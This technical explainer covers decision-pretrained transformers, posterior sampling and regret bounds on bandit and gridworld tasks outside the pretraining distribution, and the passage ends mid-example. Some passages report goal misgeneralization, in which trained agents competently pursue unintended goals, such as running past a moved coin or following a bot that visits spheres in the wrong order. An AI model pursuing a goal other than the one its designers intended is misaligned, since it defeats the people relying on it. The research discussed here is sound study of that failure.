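# How decision-pretrained transformers behave on tasks unlike their pretraining tasks, and what this shows about goal pursuit

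## How these models are trained and how a test task can differ

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network that chooses actions in an unfamiliar task by reading a record of earlier actions and rewards in that task. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to name the best action in each of many small decision problems, then froze its weights. After that, the network can learn about a new problem only from the record in its input, which researchers call the context. Getting better at a task in this way is called in-context reinforcement learning. The first DPTs were tiny and solved toy problems, but in *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one across hundreds of tasks.

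A new task may resemble the training tasks or contradict them. For example, the training tasks might nearly always reward one kind of action, while the new task rewards another. The network might then follow the rewards in its context, or it might keep acting as it did in training. The result matters to anyone who wants to know whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers intended, but it is easy to misread without knowing what behavior the training process rewards.

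### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

The simplest decision problem in this literature is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays a random reward around a fixed average. The gambler does not know the averages, and pulling an arm does not change them. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes bandits as a framework for making decisions over time under uncertainty. Lee and colleagues used five arms, with averages drawn at random between 0 and 1 and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. With this noise, an arm that averages 0.5 will beat an arm that averages 0.7 in nearly a third of single comparisons, so a gambler who settles on the first arm to pay well will often choose the wrong one.

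Regret measures the cost of such mistakes. It is the expected reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_k}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{a^*}$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_k}$ is the average payout of the arm pulled on round $k$, so luck in the actual payouts does not affect the regret. If the two arms average 0.7 and 0.5, and the gambler pulls the worse one 20 times, the regret is 20 × 0.2 = 4.

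A Markov decision process adds states. The agent is somewhere, its action moves it somewhere else, and both the reward and the next state depend on where it is and what it does. The standard example is Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid with one hidden goal square. The agent sees only its own coordinates, can step in four directions or stay put, and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 100 steps. If the goal is five steps from the start, an agent that knows the way collects about 95. An agent that stumbles on the goal at step 60 and stays there collects about 40, so its regret for that episode is about 55. (A bandit is a Markov decision process with one state and episodes one step long.)

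### Training on the best action

To build a training example for a DPT, the experimenter first draws a task from the pretraining task distribution, also called the prior. In Dark Room, this means choosing one of 80 goal squares, since Lee and colleagues kept the other 20 for testing. The experimenter then collects a context, which is a set of transitions from that task, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The transitions can come from almost any source, and in Dark Room they came from 100 steps of random wandering. The experimenter separately draws a query state, which in Dark Room can be any square on the grid, and labels it with the best action. Computing the label requires full knowledge of the task. The rule in Dark Room was to move vertically until level with the goal and then horizontally. If the query state is in row 7 and the goal is in row 2, the label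 is therefore a vertical move, even if the random walk in the context never reached the goal.

Bandit tasks need no real query state, and the label is the arm with the highest true average reward. Another arm may have a higher average in the context by luck. A network that always predicts the arm with the highest average in the context will often be wrong, so training teaches it to give less weight to averages based on few pulls.

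The network, $M_\theta$, outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise a cross-entropy loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{pre}} \sum_{j} -\log M_\theta\left(a^* \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right)$$

In this formula $a^*$ is the label, $s_{\text{query}}$ the query state, $D_j$ the first $j$ transitions of the context, and $P_{pre}$ the distribution of training examples. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the right action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it 0.1. The sum over $j$ trains the network to predict the same label from little evidence and then from more. On a five-armed bandit with no evidence, the loss is lowest when the network gives each arm a probability of one fifth. As transitions accumulate, the loss is lowest when the output matches the probability that each action is best, given the context and the pretraining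 distribution. Lee and colleagues used this to show that, under idealised assumptions, DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling (drawing a task from one's updated beliefs and acting optimally for it). However, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained DPTs violate a condition that every posterior sampler must meet.

A DPT's loss contains no term for reward, so the network is never trained to maximise reward. The experimenter uses the reward function to work out the label, but the network receives rewards only as numbers in its context, which are useful so far as they help it predict that label. Suppose the best arm averages 0.80 and the network puts most of its probability on a different arm. Its loss is the same whether that arm averages 0.79 or 0.10, whereas an algorithm that optimised reward would penalise choosing the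 0.10 arm much more heavily.

Other methods do train on reward. In RL², an older method that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, a recurrent network also adapts to new tasks from its history, but it is trained to maximise the total reward it collects. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) also distinguishes approaches that train on total reward from those that train on action labels. When training uses action labels, a network may have no need to use the rewards in its context. If every pretraining task had put the goal in the same corner of an otherwise unchanged room, those rewards would give no information about the label, and the network could reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring them. Earning plenty of reward on the pretraining tasks therefore shows that a DPT predicts the labels well, but only a test can show how it will respond to rewards that indicate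 a new goal.

After training, the model can be used offline or online. Offline, it receives a fixed dataset from the new task and takes the action with the highest probability. Online, it starts with an empty context and samples an action from its output probabilities. The result is added to the context and the cycle repeats, except that in Dark Room the context grows by a whole episode at a time. Sampling makes the online version explore. When the model has little evidence, the probabilities are spread out, so it tries several arms, and the probabilities concentrate as evidence comes in. The baseline for judging the model on other tasks is its performance on bandits from the pretraining distribution, where Lee and colleagues found that its regret matched that of two standard exploration algorithms, upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling.

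Algorithm distillation (AD) is the method most similar to DPT, and differs mainly in the label. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete learning history. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in those histories, minimising $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, $o_t$ the current observation and $a_t$ the algorithm's next action. That action need not be the best one, but the algorithm improves over the course of a history, so a transformer whose context spans several episodes must predict this improvement to predict the actions. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two methods by the information used to choose the label, which is the history and current state in AD,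 and the current state and the task itself in DPT. Neither method trains the transformer to maximise reward.

### What can change between training and test

Experimenters have changed several features of the task. Most of the examples in the table come from Lee and colleagues, and the bandit with odd and even arms comes from Laskin and colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides the example of a change in length, which involves an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, not a DPT, trained in a grid world with apples, shields and monsters.

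| What changes | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward noise | Standard deviation of 0.3 | Other standard deviations |
| Reward family | Gaussian payouts | Payouts of 0 or 1 only |
| Place of the reward, in a room | 80 goal squares | The other 20 squares |
| Place of the reward, in a bandit | Mostly odd-numbered arms | Mostly even-numbered arms |
| Dynamics | Some rearrangements of which action does what | 20 new rearrangements |
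| Length | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps |
| Source of the context | A random policy | The model's own actions |

Lengthening an episode can put an agent in situations it rarely met in training, even though it looks like the mildest change here. In the grid world of Shah and colleagues, monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so it made sense to collect shields. Later in a long episode, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters. The rules had not changed, but an agent trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples, the only objects that gave reward. A longer run can also give a DPT a context longer than any in its training.

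The source of the context can also change between training and test, even when the task distribution stays the same. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that another policy generates the histories in the training data, while the transformer generates its own at test. This mismatch can't be fully avoided, because the final model doesn't exist when the training data are generated, but its size varies. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report that methods that use expert demonstrations in pretraining often perform much worse when the test context contains mediocre actions. So when a model does badly online in a task with new rewards, part of the reason may be that its histories differ from those it saw in training.

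### Improbable and impossible tasks

Researchers use "out of distribution" for two different situations. In the bandit of Laskin and colleagues, the reward fell mostly under odd arms 95% of the time in training and mostly under even arms 95% of the time at test, so tasks that favoured even arms were improbable in training but did occur. In contrast, a goal square that Lee and colleagues held out of training had zero probability, so it lay outside the support of the pretraining distribution, which is the set of tasks with more than zero probability.

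This matters for one of Lee and colleagues' theoretical results, a bound on expected regret in small Markov decision processes. Assuming that the network has fitted the pretraining distribution perfectly, the bound grows in proportion to $\mathcal{C}$, an upper limit on how many times more probable any task is at test than in pretraining. If we read the 95% in the odd-and-even bandit as a share of tasks, tasks that favour even arms are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as probable at test. A theorem of this kind would then give a guarantee 19 times weaker. For a task that was impossible in pretraining, no finite $\mathcal{C}$ exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

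Tasks that were impossible in pretraining are not always harder, though. A held-out goal square is surrounded by training squares, so a network may well interpolate from them. Most of the changes that Lee and colleagues tested were strictly impossible in pretraining, including the new noise levels, since the reward noise in every pretraining bandit had a standard deviation of 0.3. The reversal of odd and even arms, although it sounds far more drastic, is within the support of the pretraining distribution.

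### Three outcomes to look for

Low reward on a new task can have more than one cause, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. They studied an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time, they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent could observe its past rewards, much as a DPT has them in its context. Ideally, it would follow the bot at first, detect the negative reward and start looking for the right order. Instead, it kept following the bot and accumulated more and more negative reward, while steering skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

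The same three outcomes are possible for a DPT. Suppose a Dark Room model was pretrained only on goals in the left half of the room and is tested with a goal in the right half. First, the model may find the goal and return to it in later episodes, which would show that it has learned from the new rewards. Second, it may search the left half efficiently in every episode, whatever the context shows. It would then be falling back on the prior, competently doing what suited its pretraining tasks although the rewards now favour something else. Moeini and colleagues describe a similar hypothesis about earlier networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is that the networks identify the most similar pretraining task and act as if they were in it. Third, the model may wander and bump into walls, with no pattern that would have earned reward in any task.

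The second outcome resembles goal misgeneralization, which is competent behaviour in a new situation that serves a goal other than the one intended in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They trained their best-known agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. A DPT that keeps searching the left half of the room looks similar, but it may have the wrong belief about its task rather than the wrong goal.

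The second and third outcomes both give low total reward, so distinguishing them requires looking at the model's actions, such as which arms it pulled or which squares it visited. A model that starts with the actions that used to earn reward is not making a mistake, because it has no evidence against them yet. Its later actions are more informative, once the context contains enough unrewarded attempts to show that the old actions no longer earn reward.

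## What posterior sampling predicts for a task outside the prior

Lee and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained DPT would behave exactly like posterior sampling, so we can work out what it would do on an unfamiliar task without running an experiment. A posterior sampler draws one task from its probability distribution over tasks, acts for a whole episode as if that task were the real one, then updates the distribution. (In bandits, where an episode is a single pull, researchers call this Thompson sampling.) The distribution covers only tasks from pretraining, so a test task that was improbable in pretraining can still become probable, but one that was left out will always have probability zero.

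### The equivalence theorem

Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues concerns an arbitrary current task $\tau_c$ and a fixed context $D$:

$$P_{\text{sampler}}(x \mid D, \tau_c) = P_{\text{network}}(x \mid D, \tau_c)$$

Here $x$ is any sequence of states and actions that could make up one episode. The left side is its probability under posterior sampling, and the right side is its probability under the network. Posterior sampling uses the pretraining distribution as its prior, whatever the current task is. The theorem therefore covers test tasks that pretraining excluded, but it guarantees only that the network matches the posterior sampler, and both may do badly. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the implicit posterior as concentrating on the true test task as the context grows, but this can happen only if the prior gives that task some probability.

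The proof rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the network has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, so in every context the probability it gives an action equals the conditional probability that this action is the label. The second, which Lee and colleagues call compliance, is that each action in a pretraining context can depend on the task only through what the context has already revealed. Random policies and learning algorithms that start with no knowledge of the task are compliant. An expert who already knows the best arm is not, so the theorem doesn't cover expert-biased datasets.

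Compliance matters because if such an expert had collected the pretraining contexts, frequent pulls of arm 1 would be evidence that arm 1 is best, regardless of the rewards it gave. A network that had learned this could later treat its own pulls of arm 1 as the same kind of evidence.

The proof first shows that the network's training data and posterior sampling imply the same beliefs about the task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of task $\tau$ given a pretraining context is proportional to

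$$\mathcal{T}_{pre}(\tau) \prod_j T_\tau(s'_j \mid s_j, a_j)\, R_\tau(r_j \mid s_j, a_j)\, \mathcal{D}_{pre}(a_j \mid s_j, D_{j-1})$$

$\mathcal{T}_{pre}(\tau)$ is the prior probability of the task. $T_\tau$ and $R_\tau$ are the probabilities of the observed next state and reward in that task, and $\mathcal{D}_{pre}$ is the probability that the data-collecting policy chose action $a_j$. Posterior sampling uses the same formula without the $\mathcal{D}_{pre}$ factor. Under compliance, that factor is the same for every task, so it cancels when we scale the probabilities to sum to one.

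If a network fits its pretraining labels exactly, sampling actions from its output matches posterior sampling. Suppose that, given a context, task A has a probability of 0.7 and task B has 0.3, and that arm 1 is best in A and arm 2 in B. Posterior sampling draws A, and so pulls arm 1, 70% of the time. In pretraining, 70% of the examples with this context have arm 1 as their label, so the network gives arm 1 a probability of 0.7, and sampling from its output pulls arm 1 equally often. Lee and colleagues extend the argument to longer episodes by induction over the steps.

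The same cancellation gives Proposition 6.4. If two compliant policies can produce the same contexts, such as random pulls and Thompson sampling, an exactly fitted network will be the same whichever of them collected the data. So an experimenter would have to change the task distribution to add a new task to such a network's prior, because collecting the contexts with a cleverer compliant policy wouldn't add one.

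### How actual DPTs differ from the theorem

Posterior sampling uses one sampled task for a whole episode, so a network that imitates it needs a record of its earlier actions in that episode. The DPT in the theorem therefore takes an extra input listing the states it has visited in the episode and the actions it took there. During pretraining, this input contains random states and the best actions for them.

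The DPT in the experiments has no such input and samples each action separately. Suppose its context in Dark Room leaves two equally likely goals, one four squares to its left and the other four squares to its right. Posterior sampling picks one goal and reaches it in four steps. The DPT picks a side again at every step, and its context does not grow until the episode ends, so it takes 16 steps on average to reach either square. This difference disappears in bandits. Offline use still departs from the theorem there, because the model takes the most probable action instead of sampling. If it gave arm 1 a probability of 0.7 and arm 2 a probability of 0.3, it would always pull arm 1.

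The assumption of exact fit is harder to satisfy. To support it, Lee and colleagues cite a bound on the network's squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of pretraining examples. But this bound limits the average error over pretraining contexts, so a network could be completely wrong about a context that appears once in 45,000 examples and the average would barely change. Lin and colleagues prove an approximate equivalence that allows a small error, but it holds only while the noise and the task's parameters stay within certain limits.

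Chen and colleagues tested trained networks directly. In a Gaussian bandit with a known noise level, a posterior sampler's choice depends only on each arm's number of pulls and total payout. They altered contexts without changing these numbers, either by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest payout or by replacing the payouts with others that had the same average. They then compared the network's action probabilities before and after the change, using 5,000 bandits for each test. The probabilities shifted systematically in every test of DPT. When they redesigned the network to ignore order, it passed the sorting test but still failed the substitution test.

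With 5,000 bandits, even a small shift is detectable, so these results don't show that DPTs are far from posterior sampling. One variant, which also predicts rewards, still failed even though its regret closely matched that of Thompson sampling in Gaussian bandits. The altered contexts were also unusual. The substitute noise was uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation was about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the original noise. Pretraining would almost never produce contexts with this noise, or long ones with payouts in perfect ascending order. A network that fits typical contexts well could still respond differently to these, so the failures may partly reflect the same weakness as the averaged bound.

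### The regret bound

Corollary 6.2 turns the equivalence into a guarantee for decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_{test}}[\text{Regret}] \le \widetilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\mathcal{C} H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\right), \qquad \frac{\mathcal{T}_{test}(\tau)}{\mathcal{T}_{pre}(\tau)} \le \mathcal{C} \text{ for every task } \tau$$

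The symbol $\widetilde{\mathcal{O}}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the square root of $K$, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero as $K$ increases, provided $\mathcal{C}$ is finite.

To prove this, Lee and colleagues start from a known bound on the regret of posterior sampling, averaged over the prior. If the test task makes up 1% of pretraining, then 1% of its regret is part of that average, so its regret is at most 100 times the average. It would reach that limit only if every other task had no regret. A task with zero pretraining probability contributes nothing to the average, however large its regret, so the bound does not limit regret on that task.

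A different bound is useful when only a few of the test tasks are new. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) compares Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. Over $n$ pulls, their expected total rewards differ by at most $2n^2 \cdot \text{TV} \cdot B$. TV is the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event), and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the best and worst arm.

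Suppose that 1% of test tasks are new and the rest follow the pretraining distribution. $\mathcal{C}$ is infinite, but TV is only 0.01. If $B$ is 0.6, the wrong prior reduces total reward by at most 1.2 over 10 pulls, compared with 6 for the worst possible policy. At 50 pulls the bound reaches 30, the most any policy could lose, so it is no longer informative. Because the bound is an average over test tasks, it is also consistent with complete failure on the new 1%.

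### An arm that was never the best one

A three-armed bandit shows what exact posterior sampling does when the prior excludes the test task. In every task, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other two each do so with probability 0.2. The best arm is arm 1 in task A, arm 2 in task B, and arm 3 in the test task. Pretraining is split evenly between tasks A and B.

The sampler starts with A and B at even odds and, say, pulls arm 1. That arm will probably give no reward, which is four times as likely under B as under A, so the odds move to 4:1 for B. The sampler now mostly pulls arm 2, which usually gives no reward either, and the odds move back. Arm 3 is best in neither task, so the sampler never pulls it, and its regret grows by 0.6 per step, reaching 300 after 500 pulls.

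Evidence about arm 3 would not help. If the context contained 100 pulls of arm 3, all of which paid, the odds between A and B would stay the same, because both tasks predict the same payouts for arm 3. A real network never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so it might occasionally pull arm 3 by chance. But arm 3 was never the label in pretraining, so training pushed its probability towards zero in every context.

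The sampler's posterior never converges. In the long run, the odds between the tasks are even 30% of the time, 4:1 for one of them 44% of the time, and 16:1 or more 26% of the time. So about a quarter of the time, the sampler assigns at least 94% probability to a task that is not the actual one.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, call this pattern self-defeating, because the arm that each model recommends produces evidence against that model. They classified the behavior of Thompson sampling with two arms and two candidate models, neither of which has to be true. Since the sampler never pulls arm 3, their classification fits this example too. What happens depends on which model better fits the payouts of each arm, so changing the payouts in the test task changes the outcome:

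| Payout probabilities of arms 1, 2 and 3 at test | Long-run belief | Arms pulled in the long run | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | Swings between A and B | Arms 1 and 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | Settles on A or B, depending on early luck | Only arm 1 or only arm 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | Settles on A | Only arm 1 | 0 |

All three test tasks lie outside the support of the pretraining distribution, yet in the last row the sampler ends up with no loss. It wrongly believes the task is A, since arm 1 pays less often than A predicts, but the best arm is the same in both tasks. A task outside the prior is therefore a problem for posterior sampling only if the pretraining tasks that best fit its payouts have a different best action.

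In the first row, the sampler responds to rewards throughout. It drops arm 1 when that arm stops giving rewards and returns to it when arm 2 gives less than expected. The sampler appears to be learning from its context, and in a sense it is, but it can only choose between the two explanations that pretraining supplied. If a DPT behaved this way, an experimenter could detect this limit by measuring how often it pulled arm 3 late in the run.

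### The same bandit with a prior of 1%

Suppose instead that the test task makes up 1% of pretraining and A and B make up 49.5% each. At the start, the sampler considers A 49.5 times as probable as the test task. Each pull of arm 1 then provides evidence for the test task over A, which on average amounts to

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.6 \ln 4 \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

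One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. The test task becomes as probable as A after $\ln 49.5 \approx 3.9$ nats of evidence, which takes about 4.7 pulls of arm 1. It becomes as probable as B after the same number of pulls of arm 2, so about five pulls of each are enough. For example, if arm 1 gives a reward once in five pulls, the odds between the test task and A go from 1:49.5 to 64:49.5. By this point the regret is about 6. The sampler now pulls arm 3 often, and each of those pulls provides evidence against both A and B.

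The factor $\mathcal{C}$ is 100 in this example, and the bound in Corollary 6.2 is loose. If we ignore the hidden constants and logarithmic factors, it allows a regret of $100\sqrt{3 \times 500}$, or about 3,900, after 500 pulls, although no policy's regret could exceed 300. The bound becomes informative only after about 83,000 pulls. $\mathcal{C}$ grows with 1/prior, while the number of pulls the sampler needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/prior. If the test task had a prior of one in a million, $\mathcal{C}$ would rise to a million, but the sampler would need only about 16 pulls of each arm.

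The sampler recovers this quickly because the false tasks lead it to pull arms whose payouts are evidence against those tasks. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example where this doesn't happen. Some arms are safe and known to pay half the time. A risky arm might pay with probability 3/4, but the prior probability of this is only $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the run. Pulling the safe arms gives no information about the risky one. In a run of 1,000 pulls, the prior is again one in a million, and the chance that the sampler ever tries a particular risky arm is at most one in a thousand. If that arm is good, the sampler will almost certainly never try it, and will earn an average of 0.25 less per pull than the arm would have paid.

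Such cases rule out a general guarantee of recovery in a logarithmic number of pulls. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied two arms and two candidate tasks. They found that when the true task's prior probability $p$ is small, worst-case regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T/p}$, so making the true task 100 times less probable multiplies worst-case regret by ten. In their hardest example, the best arm in the false task gives the same rewards in both tasks, so pulling it doesn't help distinguish them.

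In a long enough run, even a tiny prior on the truth should be enough. The example with safe arms is an exception because its prior on the truth shrinks as the run gets longer. Researchers call a nonzero prior on the truth a "grain of truth", and *Thompson Sampling for Complex Bandit Problems* (2013) assumes one in a general regret bound. Many other guarantees assume more. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), standard bounds for Thompson sampling rely on a spread-out prior, which ensures that the sampler tries every arm often enough. A DPT's prior comes from its pretraining tasks, which may not be spread out.

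### Wrong and undefined posteriors

When the prior on the test task is zero, the posterior in the three-arm bandit is wrong but always defined, because every sequence of payouts has nonzero probability under both A and B. The posterior can become undefined if the good arm always pays and the other arms never do. In the test task, the sampler pulls arm 1 and gets nothing, which rules out A. It then pulls arm 2 and gets nothing, which rules out B. The history is now impossible under every pretraining task, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0.

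Simchowitz and colleagues draw the same distinction. If a history is possible under the prior, the posterior is unique, even if a task outside the prior produced the history. If the history is impossible under the prior, they allow the posterior to be any distribution and suggest the prior itself as one option. Theorem 1 assumes that the conditional probabilities exist, so it doesn't predict what a DPT will do after an impossible history.

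The network still outputs an action, which depends on how it interpolates from the contexts it saw in training. Suppose the arms are numbered places along a line, and the reward in pretraining was always at an even-numbered place. At test, an offline context shows a reward at place 5. A network that had learned to go wherever the reward appeared would succeed. A network that had learned a separate response to each pretraining task might go to place 4 or 6. Both could have fitted the pretraining data perfectly. A context that shows a reward at one of Dark Room's held-out goals is likewise impossible under the pretraining prior.

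Noise often keeps the posterior defined. With Gaussian noise, for instance, any arm can produce any payout, so a bandit posterior exists however strange the test task is. Even then, the network may have had no chance to learn it. Suppose that in the original three-arm bandit, with payout probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, arms 1 and 2 have each paid twice in ten pulls. Among pretraining contexts with ten pulls of each arm, only about one in 45,000 would look like this. If arms 1 and 2 had each paid four times in 20 pulls, the figure would be about one in 350 million. Lee and colleagues pretrained their basic bandit model on 100,000 examples, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. A dataset of that size would almost certainly contain no context like the 20-pull one, so nothing in training would push the network towards the correct posterior there.

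More pretraining can bring a network closer to the posterior, but it doesn't correct a posterior that is wrong. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) separates two errors in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of choosing an action. The first is the gap between the transformer's prediction and the posterior's, which a larger transformer and more pretraining data can make as small as desired. The second is the gap between the posterior's prediction and the truth. In the three-arm bandit with a prior of zero, the second error would remain however well the network fit its training data.

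The distinction affects how to interpret a DPT's success on a new task. If a DPT trained only on A and B learned to prefer arm 3 in the noisy three-arm bandit, it could not be an exact posterior sampler, and its success would have to come from how the network generalizes. In the version without noise, either success or failure at learning to prefer arm 3 would be compatible with Theorem 1.

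## Bandits with noisier rewards, another reward family or biased data

Lee and colleagues first tested their DPT on bandits whose average payouts stayed in the same range as in pretraining. They changed only how individual payouts varied around those averages. The model still earned reward. They trained a second model on contexts in which a partial expert had pulled the best arm more often than the others. That model could often find the best arm by counting pulls, without using the rewards, so its good scores are harder to interpret.

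### The basic model on familiar bandits

Lee and colleagues pretrained the basic model on the five-armed bandits described earlier, with contexts of up to 500 pulls. For each context, they drew random pull frequencies for the five arms, then gave between 10% and 100% of the pulls to one randomly chosen arm. Some contexts therefore cover all five arms, while others consist almost entirely of pulls of one arm. Because the favoured arm is random, the model can't tell which arm is best from how often each one appears, only from the payouts.

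They compared the model with four standard algorithms. To see how these differ, suppose arm X paid 0.8 on its only pull and arm Y averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls:

| Algorithm | Picks the arm with the highest | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical mean | average so far | X |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | average plus √(1/pulls) | X (1.8 against 0.7) |
| Lower confidence bound (LCB) | average minus √(1/pulls) | Y (0.5 against −0.2) |
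| Thompson sampling | average drawn from the posterior | X about 59% of the time |

UCB favours arms with little data, which makes sense online because each pull also brings information. Offline, only a single choice is evaluated, so it makes sense to avoid those arms, as LCB does.

On 200 new bandits with offline contexts, DPT chose better arms than the empirical mean and LCB, and matched Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues point out that LCB was at a disadvantage because their method of generating contexts is as likely to favour a poor arm as a good one. Online, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling, with a total regret of about 20 after 500 pulls, judging by the plot. Pulling arms at random would give a total regret of about 167, since the best of five arms averages 5/6 and a random arm averages 1/2.

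Chen and colleagues later trained a DPT on the same bandits and found a gap between it and Thompson sampling in both regret and action probabilities. The two models are not identical, because Chen and colleagues encoded the position of each pull in the context, while Lee and colleagues left this out and shuffled the pulls. Still, it seems safer to say that a DPT comes close to Thompson sampling on familiar bandits than to say that the two are equal.

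### Noisier payouts, and payouts of 0 or 1

Lee and colleagues tested DPT with reward noise of standard deviation 0 and 0.5, after pretraining it at 0.3. DPT was about as robust as Thompson sampling, both offline and online. They also tested it on Bernoulli bandits, in which an arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. DPT again did well offline and online, although every bandit in its pretraining had Gaussian rewards.

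We would expect this from posterior sampling. An exact posterior sampler with this prior assumes that rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 in every bandit. If the true value is 0.5, the sampler gives each pull as much weight as 2.8 pulls should get (0.5²/0.3²), so it becomes confident too early and may favour the wrong arm for a while. If there is no noise, it keeps exploring even though one pull of each arm would have been enough. In both cases, its estimates approach the true averages in the long run.

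Bernoulli payouts are only slightly harder to handle. Chen and colleagues show that a posterior sampler still needs only each arm's number of pulls and total payout. For an arm that paid 7 times in 10 pulls, a sampler that assumes Gaussian noise would estimate an average payout of 0.70, give or take 0.09, while one designed for Bernoulli bandits would estimate 0.67, give or take 0.13. The two samplers will usually rank the arms in the same order.

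The pretraining task that best fits each of these test bandits is the Gaussian bandit with the same five average rewards. Both have the same best arm, so this misfit is the harmless kind described in the previous section.

A trained network could still have failed in a bandit without noise, because an arm there gives exactly the same reward every time it is pulled, and no pretraining context looks like that. The sensitivity to reward patterns that Chen and colleagues found could have caused such a failure, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that it had little effect on reward, at least at the noise levels they tried.

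These tests can't show whether a DPT would abandon a preference learned in pretraining when the rewards no longer support it, because pretraining gave it no preference among the arms. Each arm was the best one in a fifth of the pretraining tasks, and any combination of average rewards between 0 and 1 could occur. Bandits that reverse which arms were usually good in pretraining would be a much harder test.

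*Connect the Dots* (2026) uses a two-action bandit and a policy trained on reward instead of labels to show how an uneven prior changes the incentives. The policy receives a signal that indicates whether actions 1 and 2 give rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 or the reverse. If both cases are equally common, a policy averages 0.5 when it ignores the signal and 0.6 when it uses it. But if action 1 is better 90% of the time, always choosing action 1 averages 0.58, so using the signal adds only 0.02. The paper proves that training leads to a policy that uses the signal if the two cases are balanced enough. When they are imbalanced, the policy acquires a general preference for one action and generalizes poorly.

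### Contexts collected by a partial expert

Records of real decisions often come from people who already know something about the task. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues pretrained a second model, DPT-Exp, on contexts in which the favoured arm was always the best arm, using the same number of examples and the same length of training. These contexts violate the compliance condition.

Changing the policy that collects the context data does no harm by itself. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes models for 20-armed bandits where the feedback shows only which of two arms is preferred. The pretraining contexts contained uniformly random choices, but the models still performed well when the test contexts came from skewed random policies or a form of Thompson sampling. None of these policies knew the best arm in advance.

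Lee and colleagues tested DPT-Exp and the basic model offline, on contexts where the expert made 0%, 50% or 100% of the pulls. DPT-Exp behaved much like LCB and did very well on expert data. The basic model still resembled Thompson sampling.

The two models should behave differently in the 100% contexts, where all the pulls are of one arm. Suppose the pulls reveal that arm's average precisely. For the basic model, the arm could be any of the five. If it averages $\mu$, the chance that it beats the other four is $\mu^4$, and the remaining probability is split equally among them. An exactly fitted basic model therefore switches to an unseen arm whenever $\mu^4$ is below 1/5, or $\mu$ is below about 0.67. The best of five arms averages less than that in 13% of bandits, so the model would wrongly reject the expert's arm in 13% of these contexts. DPT-Exp would keep the expert's arm every time,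 regardless of its average.

LCB would also keep the most common arm, but because it penalizes arms with few pulls. That penalty shrinks as data accumulate, from 0.32 after 10 pulls to 0.10 after 100. DPT-Exp has learned that the collector usually favored the best arm, which is a reason to prefer the most common arm even when every arm has plenty of pulls. Similar scores on expert data therefore don't show that the two follow a similar rule.

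### When a poor arm has the most pulls

In one example, two arms have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, with the usual noise of 0.3. The model has to infer which arm has which average, but not the averages themselves. In every pretraining context, the collector pulled the better arm 75% of the time. The test context comes from a collector who favors the worse arm and pulled it 16 times and the better arm 4 times. In this context, each arm's observed average equals its true average.

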